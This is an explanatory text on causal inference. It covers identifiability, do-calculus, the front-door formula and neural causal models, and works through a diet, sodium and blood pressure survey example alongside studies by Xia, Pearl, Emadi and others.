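Here, a hypothesis is verifiable if there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions. If the hypothesis is false, the probability of accepting it must stay below a fixed limit at every sample size. If it is true, the probability of accepting it must approach 1 as the sample grows. The hypothesis that a coin is biased is verifiable, because enough tosses will reveal any bias. The hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair is not, because the coin could always have a bias too small to show up yet.

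Genin and Kelly had shown that a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is an open set of probability distributions. If a distribution belongs to an open set, so does every distribution close enough to it. Data can therefore verify that a coin is biased, but not that it is exactly fair. The exceptions form a meager set, which contains no open set except the empty one, so nobody could verify that the world is one of them, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. Ibeling and Icard conclude that if an assumption is strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual inferences from experiments, no experiment can verify it. Knowing the order in which the variables occur doesn't change this.

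The diet survey has a similar problem one level down. If we could assume that diet and blood pressure have no hidden common cause, and that diet comes first, 0.375 would be the right answer for do(D=1). But no survey of these two variables can confirm or refute the assumption of no common cause, because an unconfounded NCM can fit any such survey. A randomised trial could refute the assumption by giving a rate of 0.469 instead of 0.375, but it could not verify it, just as coin tosses can't verify that a coin is exactly fair. A researcher who had run the trial would no longer need the assumption.

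Causal assumptions can still be reasonable, and some are very powerful when they are true. Ibeling and Icard give an example: if the variables are continuous, there is no hidden confounding, the mechanisms are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, then observational data determine the whole model. But the reasons for believing an assumption have to come from background knowledge. Researchers sometimes defend an assumption on the grounds that it excludes only a negligible set of models. Ibeling and Icard answer that there are many negligible sets, and that excluding one rather than another needs its own justification.

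### How much information is missing

In the diet example, the answer for do(D=1) is missing one number, k, but much more can be missing in a larger system. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The gap is the length of the shortest program that prints the results of every intervention on a single variable, given the full observational distribution and the number of variables.

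Emadi's main example is a family of SCMs with n = 2m + 1 binary variables. The root is a fair coin toss, each of the m variables in layer A copies the root, and the remaining m variables form layer B. Each of the m² possible arrows from layer A to layer B can be present or absent, so the family has 2^(m²) members. A variable in layer B equals 1 only if the root and all the layer A variables that point to it equal 1.

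Without interventions, every variable in each of these SCMs equals the root, so all the variables are 0 together half the time and 1 together half the time. That fully describes the observational distribution, and the description doesn't get longer as the number of variables grows.

Now suppose we set one variable in layer A to 0. Every variable in layer B that has an arrow from it becomes 0, and the others are still 0 half the time. Each intervention of this kind reveals m arrows, and the full set of interventional answers reveals all m², so writing these answers down for a typical member of the family takes about m² bits. With m = 10, there are 21 variables, and about 10^30 different SCMs share one observational distribution. With m = 50, there are 101 variables, and the missing information is about 2,500 bits. The gap grows in proportion to the square of the number of variables.

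Observational data do not help with this family. Emadi proved that if the arrows are random, a learner with any number of observations has a probability of at most 2^(−m²) of getting all the interventional answers right, which is no better than guessing the arrows. Even if the learner only has to predict how often a randomly chosen variable in layer B is 0 after we set a randomly chosen variable in layer A to 0, the truth is 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the best prediction is wrong by 1/4 on average. However, m experiments that each set a different variable in layer A to 0 are enough to find all the arrows, provided that each experiment is large enough to measure its results exactly.

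The lower bounds apply to families that Emadi constructed to have large gaps. They hold for the worst members of those families and for nearly all members chosen at random, but they don't show that SCMs in medicine or economics have gaps this large. In the two-layer family, only two of the 2^n combinations of values occur, and few real datasets look like that.

Emadi also shows that the gap shrinks under stronger assumptions. If every combination of values has a positive probability, there is no hidden confounding, and every independence in the data follows from the graph, the gap is at most of order n log n. For 101 variables, this is roughly 530 bits instead of 2,500. If the researcher also knows the graph, the gap is a constant number of bits, however many variables there are. But with hidden confounding, a gap proportional to n can remain even if the graph is known.

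### Pearl's remark about deep learning

Pearl argues from the gap between the levels that deep-learning systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions" if they use only level 1 data and have no causal model. This much-discussed remark, which Xia and colleagues quote with both conditions, comes from *The Book of Why* (2018), a popular book he wrote with Dana Mackenzie. In an article from the same period, Pearl (2018) describes seven tasks that causal models have accomplished but that are out of reach for systems that learn only associations.

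Many AI systems don't meet the condition that the data be purely observational. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, at level 2. Language models learn from text, which includes reports of randomised trials and plain statements about what causes what.

Thomas's essay applies the argument about observational data to large AI models. It argues against the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations converge on a single picture of reality as the models and their training data grow. Thomas objects that models could agree perfectly on observations without being able to predict what happens under an intervention. The hundred unconfounded diet networks are an example. The objection is sound for models that learn only from passive observations, but weaker for models whose training data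 includes descriptions of experiments. Emadi is more careful on this point, and notes that the result about observational learners doesn't directly apply to tests that give a language model a causal graph or a story.

Pearl's condition must require more than having some causal model, because every NCM is one. All four diet NCMs have mechanisms and give a definite answer for do(D=1), but nothing outside the survey supports their arrows and hidden influences. If a doctor could tell the researcher that blood pressure doesn't affect diet, for example, the researcher could discard the reversed NCM.

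## What does a causal graph add, and when does it make the answer unique?

Most of the information in a causal graph lies in the arrows it leaves out. A doctor who knows that blood pressure doesn't affect diet can leave out the arrow from B to D. Without that arrow, forcing people's blood pressure up or down can't change what they eat, so P(D | do(B=b)) = P(D). If there is also no dashed arrow between B and D, the association in the survey can only come from the effect of diet on blood pressure, so P(B | do(D=d)) = P(B | D=d). Each equation sets an interventional distribution equal to an observational one.

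An arrow that is present makes a weaker claim. It allows one variable to influence another, but the influence may be zero.

### Wiring the networks

A graph-constrained NCM is an NCM whose networks follow a given causal graph. Xia and colleagues build one with two rules:

- The network for a variable receives the observed variables that have one-way arrows into it, and no other observed variables.
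- For each set of variables in which dashed arrows join every pair, there is one uniform random number, and the network for every variable in the set receives it. The set must be maximal, which means that no other variable could join it.

A variable with no dashed arrows forms its own set, so its network has a random number that it shares with no other network. In the diet graph, D and B form one set and share one number.

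Suppose dashed arrows join X to Y and Y to Z, but not X to Z. The maximal sets are {X, Y} and {Y, Z}, so the model uses two random numbers, one for each set, and the network for Y receives both. If all three networks received the same random number, X and Z would also be confounded, which the graph rules out.

If a dashed arrow also joins X and Z, the only maximal set is {X, Y, Z}, so all three networks share one number. A separate number for each pair would not be enough. For example, one hidden coin toss in an SCM could set all three variables, so that they always agree. With pairwise numbers, X could always agree with Y only if it depended on nothing but the number it shares with Y, and it could always agree with Z only if it depended on nothing but the number it shares with Z. These two numbers are independent, so X would have to be constant.

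The rules fix the inputs of each network and leave all the weights free, so a graph defines a whole family of NCMs.

### What the wiring guarantees

Every graph-constrained NCM obeys all the constraints that its graph places on interventions, whatever its weights, even the random ones it has before training. This is because the NCM's causal graph is the graph used to build it, and Bareinboim and colleagues had already shown that every SCM obeys the constraints of its own graph. Someone who trained a separate generative model for each intervention would have to impose every constraint during training, and Xia and colleagues point out that there are many even for three binary variables.

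A second theorem shows that for every SCM with a given graph, some NCM constrained by that graph matches it at level 2, so restricting the networks in this way doesn't exclude the true interventional distributions. The match also holds at level 3. The proof uses the result of Zhang and colleagues from an earlier section.

### What it means for an effect to be identifiable

An effect is identifiable if the graph and the data leave only one possible value for it. Formally, let G be a causal graph and P(V) an observational distribution in which every combination of values has a positive probability. The effect P(y | do(x)) is identifiable from G and P(V) if

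P^{M1}(y | do(x)) = P^{M2}(y | do(x))

for every pair of SCMs M1 and M2 that both have the graph G and the observational distribution P(V). The superscript marks the model that gives the probability.

The definition doesn't refer to the true SCM, which nobody can observe. If all the candidate SCMs give the same answer and the true SCM is one of them, that answer is correct, and we don't need to know which candidate is the true one.

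We can write the same definition with graph-constrained NCMs in place of M1 and M2. The third theorem of Xia and colleagues shows that the two definitions are equivalent. If all SCMs that have the graph and fit the data give the same answer, so do the NCMs among them. If two of these SCMs give different answers, the second theorem guarantees an NCM that matches each of them at level 2, so these two NCMs also fit the data and give different answers.

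In the diet example, the graph has a one-way arrow from D to B and a dashed arrow between them. Of the four networks in the previous section, the one-way arrow rules out only the reversed one, in which blood pressure affects diet. The unconfounded, maximising and minimising networks remain, because the dashed arrow allows hidden confounding of any strength, including none. They give 0.375, 0.648 and 0.211 for do(D=1), so the effect is not identifiable. The number k of low-vegetable eaters who would have high blood pressure after switching diet can still be anything from 0 to 112.

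### Recording sodium

Xia and colleagues then suppose that the researcher goes back and also records sodium intake, S, which is 1 for a high-sodium diet. The mechanisms are:

D ← (not U_D) and (not U_DB)

S ← (not D) xor U_S

B ← (S or U_DB) xor U_B

This is the original diet model with one intermediate step made explicit. Substituting the formula for S into the formula for B gives the old formula for B, with U_B1 and U_B2 renamed U_S and U_B. Every probability involving only diet and blood pressure is therefore unchanged, and the true rate under do(D=1) is still 120/256.

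The graph now has arrows from D to S and from S to B, and a dashed arrow between D and B. It leaves out a direct arrow from D to B, so diet affects blood pressure only through sodium. It also leaves out dashed arrows between D and S and between S and B, so no hidden factor influences sodium together with either of the others. The survey of 256 people becomes:

| Diet | Sodium | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
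|---|---|---|---|
| Low-vegetable | Low | 13 | 15 |
| Low-vegetable | High | 21 | 63 |
| High-vegetable | Low | 81 | 27 |
| High-vegetable | High | 9 | 27 |

These numbers determine k. On the high-vegetable diet, 108 of 144 people, or three quarters, have low sodium. Diet and sodium share no hidden cause, so if the 112 low-vegetable eaters switched, three quarters of them, or 84, would have low sodium too, and the other 28 would have high sodium.

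We also need to know how common high blood pressure would be among them at each sodium level. We can get this from the survey because some low-vegetable eaters already have low sodium, and within this group sodium varies for reasons unrelated to blood pressure, as if assigned by lottery. Of the 28 with low sodium, 15 have high blood pressure, and of the 84 with high sodium, 63 do. After the switch we would expect 84 × 15/28 = 45 cases among those with low sodium and 28 × 63/84 = 21 among those with high sodium. So k is 66, and the rate under do(D=1) is (54 + 66)/256 = 120/256, or 0.46875.

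### Do-calculus

Pearl's 1995 do-calculus is a general method for finding arguments like this one. It consists of three rules for rewriting a probability that contains a do. Roughly, they are:

1. Drop or add an observation Z when Z carries no further information about the outcome.
2. Exchange do(Z=z) for the observation Z=z when the only link between Z and the outcome is the effect of Z.
3. Drop or add do(Z=z) when Z has no effect on the outcome.

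Each rule has an exact condition that we can check by tracing paths through the graph. We try to rewrite the effect, step by step, until no do remains. If we succeed, we can compute the resulting formula from observational data.

For the sodium graph, we first split the effect by sodium level:

P(B=1 | do(D=1)) = Σ_s P(S=s | do(D=1)) × P(B=1 | do(D=1), S=s)

The first factor equals P(S=s | D=1) by rule 2, because diet and sodium have no hidden common cause. In the second factor, rule 2 turns the observation S=s into do(S=s), because once an intervention has set the diet, nothing links sodium and blood pressure except the effect of sodium. Rule 3 then removes do(D=1), because diet has no route to blood pressure other than sodium. This leaves P(B=1 | do(S=s)), which we split by diet:

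P(B=1 | do(S=s)) = Σ_d P(B=1 | do(S=s), D=d) × P(D=d | do(S=s))

Sodium doesn't affect diet, so rule 3 turns the last factor into P(D=d). Among people on the same diet, sodium and blood pressure are linked only by the effect of sodium, so rule 2 turns the other factor into P(B=1 | S=s, D=d). Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

P(B=1 | do(D=1)) = Σ_s P(S=s | D=1) × Σ_d P(B=1 | D=d, S=s) × P(D=d)

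With the survey's numbers, the inner sum is

- (15/28)(112/256) + (27/108)(144/256) = 96/256 for low sodium
- (63/84)(112/256) + (27/36)(144/256) = 192/256 for high sodium

These are the rates of high blood pressure if everyone had low sodium and if everyone had high sodium. The high-vegetable diet gives low sodium to three quarters of people, so the answer is (3/4)(96/256) + (1/4)(192/256) = 120/256, as before.

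Researchers proved in 2006 that the three rules are complete, which means that if no sequence of steps removes every do, the effect is not identifiable. Efficient algorithms find the formula when it exists.

### Computing the effect from a fitted network

An NCM gives the same answer without the formula. Xia and colleagues proved that if an NCM follows the true graph and fits the observational distribution exactly, and the effect is identifiable, then replacing the mechanism for X with the constant x gives the true P(y | do(x)). This holds because some NCM with this graph matches the true interventional distributions, and identifiability means that every NCM with the same graph and observational distribution gives the same P(y | do(x)).

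The fitted mechanisms can be quite unlike the true ones. This is an NCM for the sodium graph, in which D and B share the random number Û_DB and S has its own, Û_S:

- D is 1 if Û_DB is at least 112/256.
- On the low-vegetable diet, S is 1 if Û_S is at least 1/4. On the high-vegetable diet, S is 1 if Û_S is at least 3/4.
- With low sodium, B is 1 if Û_DB is between 52/256 and 112/256 or is at least 220/256. With high sodium, B is 1 if Û_DB is between 28/256 and 112/256 or is at least 148/256.

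The network reproduces all eight numbers in the survey. To carry out do(D=1), we replace the rule for D with the constant 1. Sodium is then low with probability 3/4. The two intervals that give high blood pressure have a total length of 60/256 + 36/256 = 96/256 at low sodium and 84/256 + 108/256 = 192/256 at high sodium. The probability of high blood pressure under do(D=1) is therefore 3/4 × 96/256 + 1/4 × 192/256 = 120/256, as before.

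In this network, more sodium never lowers anyone's blood pressure. In the true SCM it does so for 48 of the 256 people, those with U_DB = 0 and U_B = 1, whose blood pressure is high only when their sodium is low. This difference changes no level 2 answer, but it does change some level 3 answers. Among low-vegetable eaters with high blood pressure, the share who would still have had it on the high-vegetable diet is 48/78 in the true SCM and 66/78 in the network. The graph and the survey therefore uniquely determine the interventional answer but not this counterfactual one.

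Once we have fitted a whole model, we can use it to answer several questions. The network above also gives 168/256 for do(D=0) and 96/256 for do(S=0) without any more training, and it can generate as many simulated people as we like under each intervention. With do-calculus, each effect needs its own formula and estimate. Xia and colleagues suggest that a researcher could combine the two methods, using a symbolic algorithm to decide whether an effect is identifiable, since it makes no statistical errors, and then an NCM to estimate the effect.

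### Agreement in a class that is too small

By the third theorem, if all the NCMs that fit give the same answer, so do all the SCMs that fit. Smaller classes of models don't have this property. The unconfounded networks in the previous section, for example, all gave the same wrong answer because their class excludes hidden confounding.

Xia and colleagues also describe a class that does include hidden confounding and fails anyway. Each binary variable in it is the xor of its parents and of some on-off signals, and each signal is on when a random number falls in a certain interval. For the diet graph, this means:

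D ← 1 if Û is between a_D and b_D

B ← D xor (1 if Û is between a_B and b_B)

The class has only four numbers to fit, which makes training easy, and it can fit the diet survey exactly. For instance, D can use the interval from 0 to 144/256 and B the interval from 54/256 to 222/256.

Every member of the class that fits the survey gives the same rate for do(D=1), 88/256 or about 0.344, because B always depends on D in these models. If the signal is off, blood pressure is high only on the high-vegetable diet, and if the signal is on, it is high only on the low-vegetable diet. Switching diets would therefore change everyone's blood pressure from high to normal or from normal to high. Of the 112 low-vegetable eaters, the 78 with high blood pressure would all have normal blood pressure after switching, and the 34 with normal blood pressure would all have high blood pressure, so k = 34. In the true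 model, 64 people have the same blood pressure on either diet. By luck, the class still gives the correct rate for do(D=0), 168/256.

The fitted models would all agree on 0.344 because of the xor formula, which is an assumption about how blood pressure works that no doctor had made. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that the data had settled the question. Agreement is evidence about the world only if the model class contains a match for every SCM that has the assumed graph. Simpler models are easier to train, but their agreement no longer shows that the data settle the question.

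### Models without hidden confounding

In a Markovian model, which has no dashed arrows, every interventional question is identifiable. The answer is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

where z runs over the combinations of values of all the variables that X doesn't affect. This is the back-door adjustment formula. It compares people who are alike in everything that came before X, and then averages over the population.

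If the researcher could record the hidden factor in the diet model as a third variable, H, the graph would have arrows from H to D, from H to B, and from D to B, and no dashed arrows. For the low-vegetable diet, the formula gives (3/4)(64/256) + (5/8)(192/256) = 168/256, which is the true rate under do(D=0).

The formula fails for the high-vegetable diet because none of the 64 people with the factor eat it, so their rate of high blood pressure on it, P(B=1 | D=1, H=1), is undefined. If everyone ate this diet, the 192 people without the factor would account for 72 cases, and the other 64 people could add anywhere from 0 to 64. The rate under do(D=1) could therefore be anywhere from 72/256 to 136/256. The claim that "every question is identifiable" thus assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, and recording more variables makes this condition harder to meet.

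The first neural models with a causal graph were Markovian. In *CausalGAN*, Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017) trained networks to generate pictures of faces with labels such as "male" and "mustache". Networks wired according to a causal graph first produce the labels, and another network then produces a face that fits them. If gender affects moustaches, keeping only the generated faces with a moustache gives men, while do(Mustache=1) gives both men and women with moustaches. Earlier GANs that accepted labels chose each label independently, which amounts to using a graph with no arrows between the labels.

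Kocaoglu and colleagues acknowledge that gender and moustaches may have unobserved common causes and say that they ignore them. They rely on a well-known result: two models without hidden confounding that have the same graph and the same observational distribution also have the same interventional distributions. They note that many sets of mechanisms fit the data and that training finds one of them, but under their assumptions all of these sets give the same interventional distributions.

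Their guarantee requires every combination of labels to have a positive probability, but no woman in their dataset has a moustache. The trained model did produce images of women with moustaches if training stopped early enough, but the data don't determine what those faces should look like, just as the survey doesn't determine how people with the hidden factor would fare on a high-vegetable diet.

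CausalGAN could not answer counterfactual questions about a particular picture, because it had no practical way to work out which noise had produced it. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) solved this with networks that can infer the noise, exactly or approximately, from a variable and its parents. The paper applied the model to brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health database, to generate pictures of how a person's brain would look at another age. The model gives each variable its own independent noise and so assumes there is no hidden confounding, which the paper lists as a limitation.

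*Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews the many deep structural causal models that followed, focusing on counterfactual questions where the causal structure is known. For the models that assume no hidden confounding, that assumption generally makes interventional effects identifiable.

### When the graph is wrong

A model with the wrong graph can fit the data perfectly. Kocaoglu and colleagues warn that if the model's graph has arrows that conflict with the true graph, its conditional distributions will still be right but its interventional distributions will be wrong.

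Pawlowski and colleagues measured the damage in a case where they knew the truth. They altered a collection of handwritten digits so that thicker digits were also brighter, and trained three models on the result. The first had the correct graph, in which thickness affects brightness and both affect the image. The second left out the arrow from thickness to brightness. The third left out all the arrows. They then asked each model what particular digits would look like if they were thicker, and compared the answers with the true images:

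| Model | Average error per pixel |
|---|---|
| Correct graph | 17.6 |
| No arrow from thickness to brightness | 31.8 |
| No arrows | 41.6 |

The second model made the digits thicker without making them brighter, and the third didn't change them at all. Comparing how well the models fit the data would not have revealed the second model's error, because it scored better than the model with the correct graph on the paper's overall measure of fit (−5,527 against −5,693, where higher is better). This measure depends almost entirely on how well a model reproduces pixels. Only the small part that concerns brightness was better for the model with the correct graph.

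The answer in the sodium example is just as fragile. Suppose vegetables also lower blood pressure through potassium, which the survey didn't record. The true graph then also has a direct arrow from D to B, and the survey no longer shows how people who eat few vegetables would respond to a high-vegetable diet, because none of them eat one. The rate under do(D=1) could again be anything from 0.211 to 0.648. But a researcher who left out the direct arrow would still get 0.469 from every network that fits the survey data.

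No survey of these three variables could reveal the mistake. As long as the eight numbers are all positive, we can choose cut-offs for a network like the one above that reproduce them without a direct arrow. The researcher has to justify leaving out the arrow with knowledge about food and the body, or with an experiment.

Including an unnecessary arrow in the graph is safer than omitting a real one. With an unnecessary arrow, the true SCM still satisfies all the graph's constraints, so any effect that is identifiable from the graph still comes out right, though fewer effects are identifiable. If a real arrow is missing, the fitted networks can all give the same wrong answer. A researcher who is unsure about an arrow should therefore include it and check whether the effect is still identifiable. Including the direct arrow from diet to blood pressure makes the effect unidentifiable.

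## Can training a network reveal whether an effect is identifiable?

An effect is identifiable if every graph-constrained NCM that fits the data gives it the same value. There are infinitely many such NCMs, but we only need to find the one that gives the effect its smallest value and the one that gives it its largest. If these two agree, so do all the others, because their values lie in between. Xia and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that decides whether an effect is identifiable and, if it is, estimates it.

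### The search for two extremes

The algorithm starts from a causal graph, an observational distribution and an effect P(y | do(x)). It has four steps:

1. Build an NCM wired according to the graph.
2. Among all the weights with which the NCM reproduces the observational distribution exactly, find those that make P(y | do(x)) as small as possible.
3. Among the same weights, find those that make it as large as possible.
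4. If the two values differ, report that the effect is not identifiable. If they are equal, return the common value.

For the diet graph, the search should end with networks that behave like the minimising and maximising NCMs from earlier, which give 54/256 and 166/256 for do(D=1). The max-min gap is the difference between these two values, 112/256 or about 0.44, so the effect is not identifiable. Once the researcher records sodium, both networks give 120/256, even if their mechanisms differ.

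Xia and colleagues proved that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that it reports an effect as identifiable exactly when it is. If the minimum and maximum differ, the two networks have the same graph and the same observational distribution but different effects, so the effect is not identifiable. If the two are equal, every NCM with this graph that fits the data gives the same effect, because any other value would be below the minimum or above the maximum. By the equivalence theorem in the previous section, every SCM with this graph and observational distribution then gives that value too, including the true SCM, so the value is correct.

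The proof assumes that the graph is right, that we know the observational distribution exactly, that every combination of values has positive probability, and that training finds the true extremes. It also assumes that the class of networks can represent every causal model with that graph. If we ran the same search with the restricted xor models from the previous section, both extremes for the diet graph would be 88/256, and the algorithm would wrongly report that the effect is identifiable.

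### A network that can be trained

The step networks in the representation theorem have no useful gradient for training, so Xia and colleagues use a smoother design, which they describe for binary variables.

The network for a variable takes the variable's parents and shared uniform noise as inputs and outputs a number z, which can be anything. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a probability p between 0 and 1, and the variable then equals 1 with probability p. In an SCM, all chance has to come from the noise, so each variable also gets two random numbers of its own, g_0 and g_1, from the standard Gumbel distribution. (Taking −log(−log u) of a uniform random number u gives a Gumbel number.) The variable equals 1 if

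g_1 + log p > g_0 + log(1 − p)

and 0 otherwise. The difference between two Gumbel numbers exceeds any value t with probability 1/(1 + e^t), and with t = log((1 − p)/p) this is exactly p.

Suppose the network for blood pressure outputs 0.6 for a simulated person. The sigmoid gives a probability of high blood pressure of p ≈ 0.646, so log p ≈ −0.437 and log(1 − p) ≈ −1.038. If g_1 is 0.1 and g_0 is 0.9, adding them gives −0.337 for high blood pressure and −0.138 for normal blood pressure. The larger sum determines the outcome, so this person has normal blood pressure, although high blood pressure was more likely.

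No two variables share Gumbel noise, so the noise adds no hidden confounding, and the model keeps the graph it was built from. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The network can therefore get arbitrarily close to, but not exactly match, a model in which all 112 low-vegetable eaters would have high blood pressure after switching.

### Calculating probabilities

Training needs the probability that the model gives to each row of the data. Once we fix the shared noise, the only chance left is each variable's own, so the probability of a row is a product with one factor for each variable. We then average this product over m random draws of the shared noise, an approach known as Monte Carlo estimation:

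P(v | do(x)) ≈ (1/m) Σ_j Π_i P(v_i | parents of V_i, û_j)

Here û_j is the j-th draw, and the product leaves out any variable that the intervention sets. With no intervention, the product covers all the variables and gives the observational probability.

For example, suppose we take two draws for the diet graph. With the first, the networks give the high-vegetable diet a probability of 0.9 and high blood pressure on that diet a probability of 0.2. With the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The estimated share of people who eat the high-vegetable diet and have high blood pressure is (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.17. Under do(D=1), the factors for diet drop out, so the rate of high blood pressure is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. Among people who choose the diet, whose estimated share is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, the rate is 0.17/0.55, or about 0.31. It is lower because the draw that makes the diet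 likely also makes high blood pressure unlikely.

If the graph has other variables, we also have to sum the probabilities over every combination of their values. Each extra binary variable doubles the number of terms, so this version of the calculation is practical only for small graphs.

### Fitting the data while pushing the effect

The two networks have to fit the data and reach for an extreme at the same time. Xia and colleagues put both goals into one loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For the maximising network and n rows of data v_1 to v_n, the loss is

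(1/n) Σ_k −log P(v_k) − λ log P(y | do(x))

The first term is small when the model gives the observed rows a high probability. For the maximising network, the second term is small when the effect is large. The minimising network's second term is −λ log(1 − P(y | do(x))), which is small when the effect is small.

If the penalty weight λ is too small, the second term has almost no effect on training, and the two networks may end up close together even when the effect is not identifiable. If λ is too large, the networks fit the data poorly in order to reach their extremes, and a gap opens between them even when the effect is identifiable. Xia and colleagues start with λ = 1 so that the networks move apart quickly, then lower it on a logarithmic scale to 0.001 so that the networks fit the data closely by the end of training.

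We can work out how much this matters in a simple case. Suppose the diet graph had no dashed arrow, so that the effect of do(D=1) was identifiable and equal to 0.375. In the survey, 0.5625 of people eat the high-vegetable diet, and 0.2109 eat it and have high blood pressure. With λ held fixed and perfect training, the loss is smallest at

- (0.2109 + λ)/(0.5625 + λ) for the maximising network
- 0.2109/(0.5625 + λ) for the minimising network

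With λ = 1, the maximising network's answer is 0.775 and the minimising network's is 0.135, a gap of 0.64 even though the data determine the effect completely. With λ = 0.001, the answers are 0.376 and 0.374. The real diet graph, however, has a dashed arrow, so the maximising network can raise its answer without fitting the survey any worse, and the gap stays wide however small λ becomes.

### Deciding whether the gap is zero

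In practice, the gap is never exactly zero. The networks are trained on a sample rather than the full distribution, training stops short of the best weights, the probabilities are estimated from a limited number of random draws, and λ never reaches zero. Xia and colleagues therefore call an effect identifiable if the gap is below a threshold τ. This test can be wrong, because a maximising network that gets stuck at too low a value can hide a real gap, and two networks that misfit the data in different ways can create a false one.

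Because the results can vary with the random starting weights, they train the pair of networks four times on the same data. They report the effect as identifiable if the average gap plus 1.65 standard errors is below τ, and as not identifiable otherwise. For example, gaps of 0.012, 0.018, 0.009 and 0.021 average 0.015, and 1.65 standard errors add about 0.004. With a total of about 0.019, the effect would be reported as identifiable at thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 but not at 0.01.

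Xia and colleagues describe this as a test with 95% confidence, which overstates it. The figure 1.65 is suitable for a large number of runs, but with only four the standard value is about 2.35. The four runs also share one dataset, so the test does not account for how the gap would vary from one sample of people to another.

### The test on eight graphs

Xia and colleagues tried the method on eight small graphs in which X affects Y. The effect of X on Y is identifiable in four of them and not in the other four:

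| Graph | Structure | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Back-door | A recorded variable affects both X and Y | Yes |
| Front-door | X affects Y only through a recorded variable, and X and Y share a hidden cause (the sodium graph) | Yes |
| M | A recorded variable shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y | Yes |
| Napkin | A chain of two recorded variables leads to X, and the first shares hidden causes with X and with Y | Yes |
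| Bow | X and Y share a hidden cause (the diet graph) | No |
| Extended bow | A larger version of the bow | No |
| Instrument | A bow, plus a recorded variable that affects Y only through X | No |
| Bad M | A variant of the M graph | No |

For each graph they ran 20 trials, each time generating a random SCM with that graph. They used the response-function construction described earlier so that any behaviour the graph allows could occur. They drew 10,000 rows of binary data from the SCM and trained the pair of networks for 3,000 epochs, or passes through the data, using 20,000 noise draws to estimate each probability. They pushed the average treatment effect, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), up in one network and down in the other.

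In the four identifiable graphs, the gap shrank slowly towards zero, and the share of correct verdicts rose during training. In the other four, the gap grew quickly and stayed wide. Verdicts for these four were mostly correct throughout training, and always correct for the bow and instrument graphs.

The bow is an easy case because the average treatment effect has a wide range. In the diet survey, the rate under do(D=1) can vary by 112/256 and the rate under do(D=0) by 144/256. The effect can therefore vary by 256/256 = 1, as it can for any binary data with this graph. This is far above the thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 that Xia and colleagues tried. Effects that are not identifiable but have a narrow range are much harder to detect, as they acknowledge.

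Xia and colleagues also explain how to choose a threshold more systematically, by looking at how the gaps are distributed in preliminary experiments. In theirs, most gaps for identifiable effects were below 0.03 by the end of training, and most gaps for other effects were above it. But this only works if we already know which effects are identifiable. The size of a false gap depends on the graph, the networks and the amount of data, so a researcher with a new problem would have to repeat this on simulated cases with known answers. Xia and colleagues make no formal claims about what happens when training is imperfect.

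The whole experiment trained 640 pairs of networks in about 150 hours on graphics processors, or about 14 minutes per pair. Using one dataset to judge whether one effect was identifiable took nearly an hour.

### Deciding from the graph alone

Nobody needs to train a network to classify these eight graphs, because do-calculus settles all of them. An algorithm can also do the work without any search for the right sequence of rules. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, describes a modern form of this procedure, the ID algorithm, which needs only the graph and the question:

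1. List the outcome and every variable that can influence it along one-way arrows without going through the variable we intervene on.
2. Sort the listed variables into groups. Two variables belong to the same group if dashed arrows between listed variables link them, directly or in a chain.
3. For each group, try to "fix" every variable outside it, one at a time. We can fix a variable unless some other variable is both downstream of it and linked to it by a chain of dashed arrows. Fixing a variable deletes all the arrows that point into it, including dashed ones.
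4. If this works for every group, the effect is identifiable. Otherwise it is not.

In the sodium graph, the list for the effect of D on B contains B and S. No dashed arrow links them, so they form two groups. For the group S, we first fix B, which has nothing downstream. This deletes the dashed arrow between D and B, so we can fix D as well. For the group B, we first fix S, which has no dashed arrows. This deletes the arrow from D to S, so D no longer has anything downstream and we can fix it too. Since the fixing succeeds for both groups, the effect is identifiable.

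In the original diet graph, the only group is B, and we have to fix D. We can't, because B is both downstream of D and linked to it by a dashed arrow, so the effect is not identifiable.

Fixing a variable only deletes arrows, and deleting an arrow never stops us from fixing another variable. The algorithm therefore never has to undo a step, and its running time grows as a low power of the number of variables. Like the neural search, it is sound and complete, but it uses no data, threshold or training. When the effect is identifiable, the algorithm also gives the formula for it. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) uses a simplified version that returns only whether the effect is identifiable.

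Exact methods can still contain human mistakes. Whenever the ID algorithm fails, the graph contains a structure known as a hedge. An earlier paper claimed that an effect is not identifiable if there is a hedge for any part of the intervention. Shpitser gives a counterexample in which the effect of setting two variables together is identifiable, although the effect of setting only one of them is not. A researcher relying on the published criterion would wrongly conclude that the joint effect is not identifiable, but the ID algorithm gives the correct answer.

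### Reasons to train a network anyway

Xia and colleagues accept that symbolic algorithms are deterministic and always give the right answer, and they leave the choice of method to the analyst. As the previous section described, a complete model can simulate data and produce many estimates without retraining, but these are reasons to estimate with an NCM, not to use one to decide identifiability. The max-min search pushes its networks towards the extremes of one effect, so each new effect needs a new pair. A single fitted model can be used to answer many questions only after a separate check has shown that the answers are identifiable.

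Combining symbolic identification with neural estimation requires training only one NCM, with no penalty term. It also removes the threshold, the reruns and the risk of a wrong answer about identifiability. For a known graph and an ordinary interventional question, there is little reason to prefer the max-min search.

*Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (2024) relies even more on the symbolic algorithm. Its method, ID-GEN, follows the ID algorithm step by step, trains a generative model for each piece of the formula, and connects the models into a network that produces samples from the interventional distribution. If the effect is not identifiable, it reports failure. For the sodium graph, such a method could follow the front-door formula term by term. It would draw a sodium level from people on the high-vegetable diet, then a diet at random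 from the whole population, and then a blood pressure from people with the drawn diet and sodium level.

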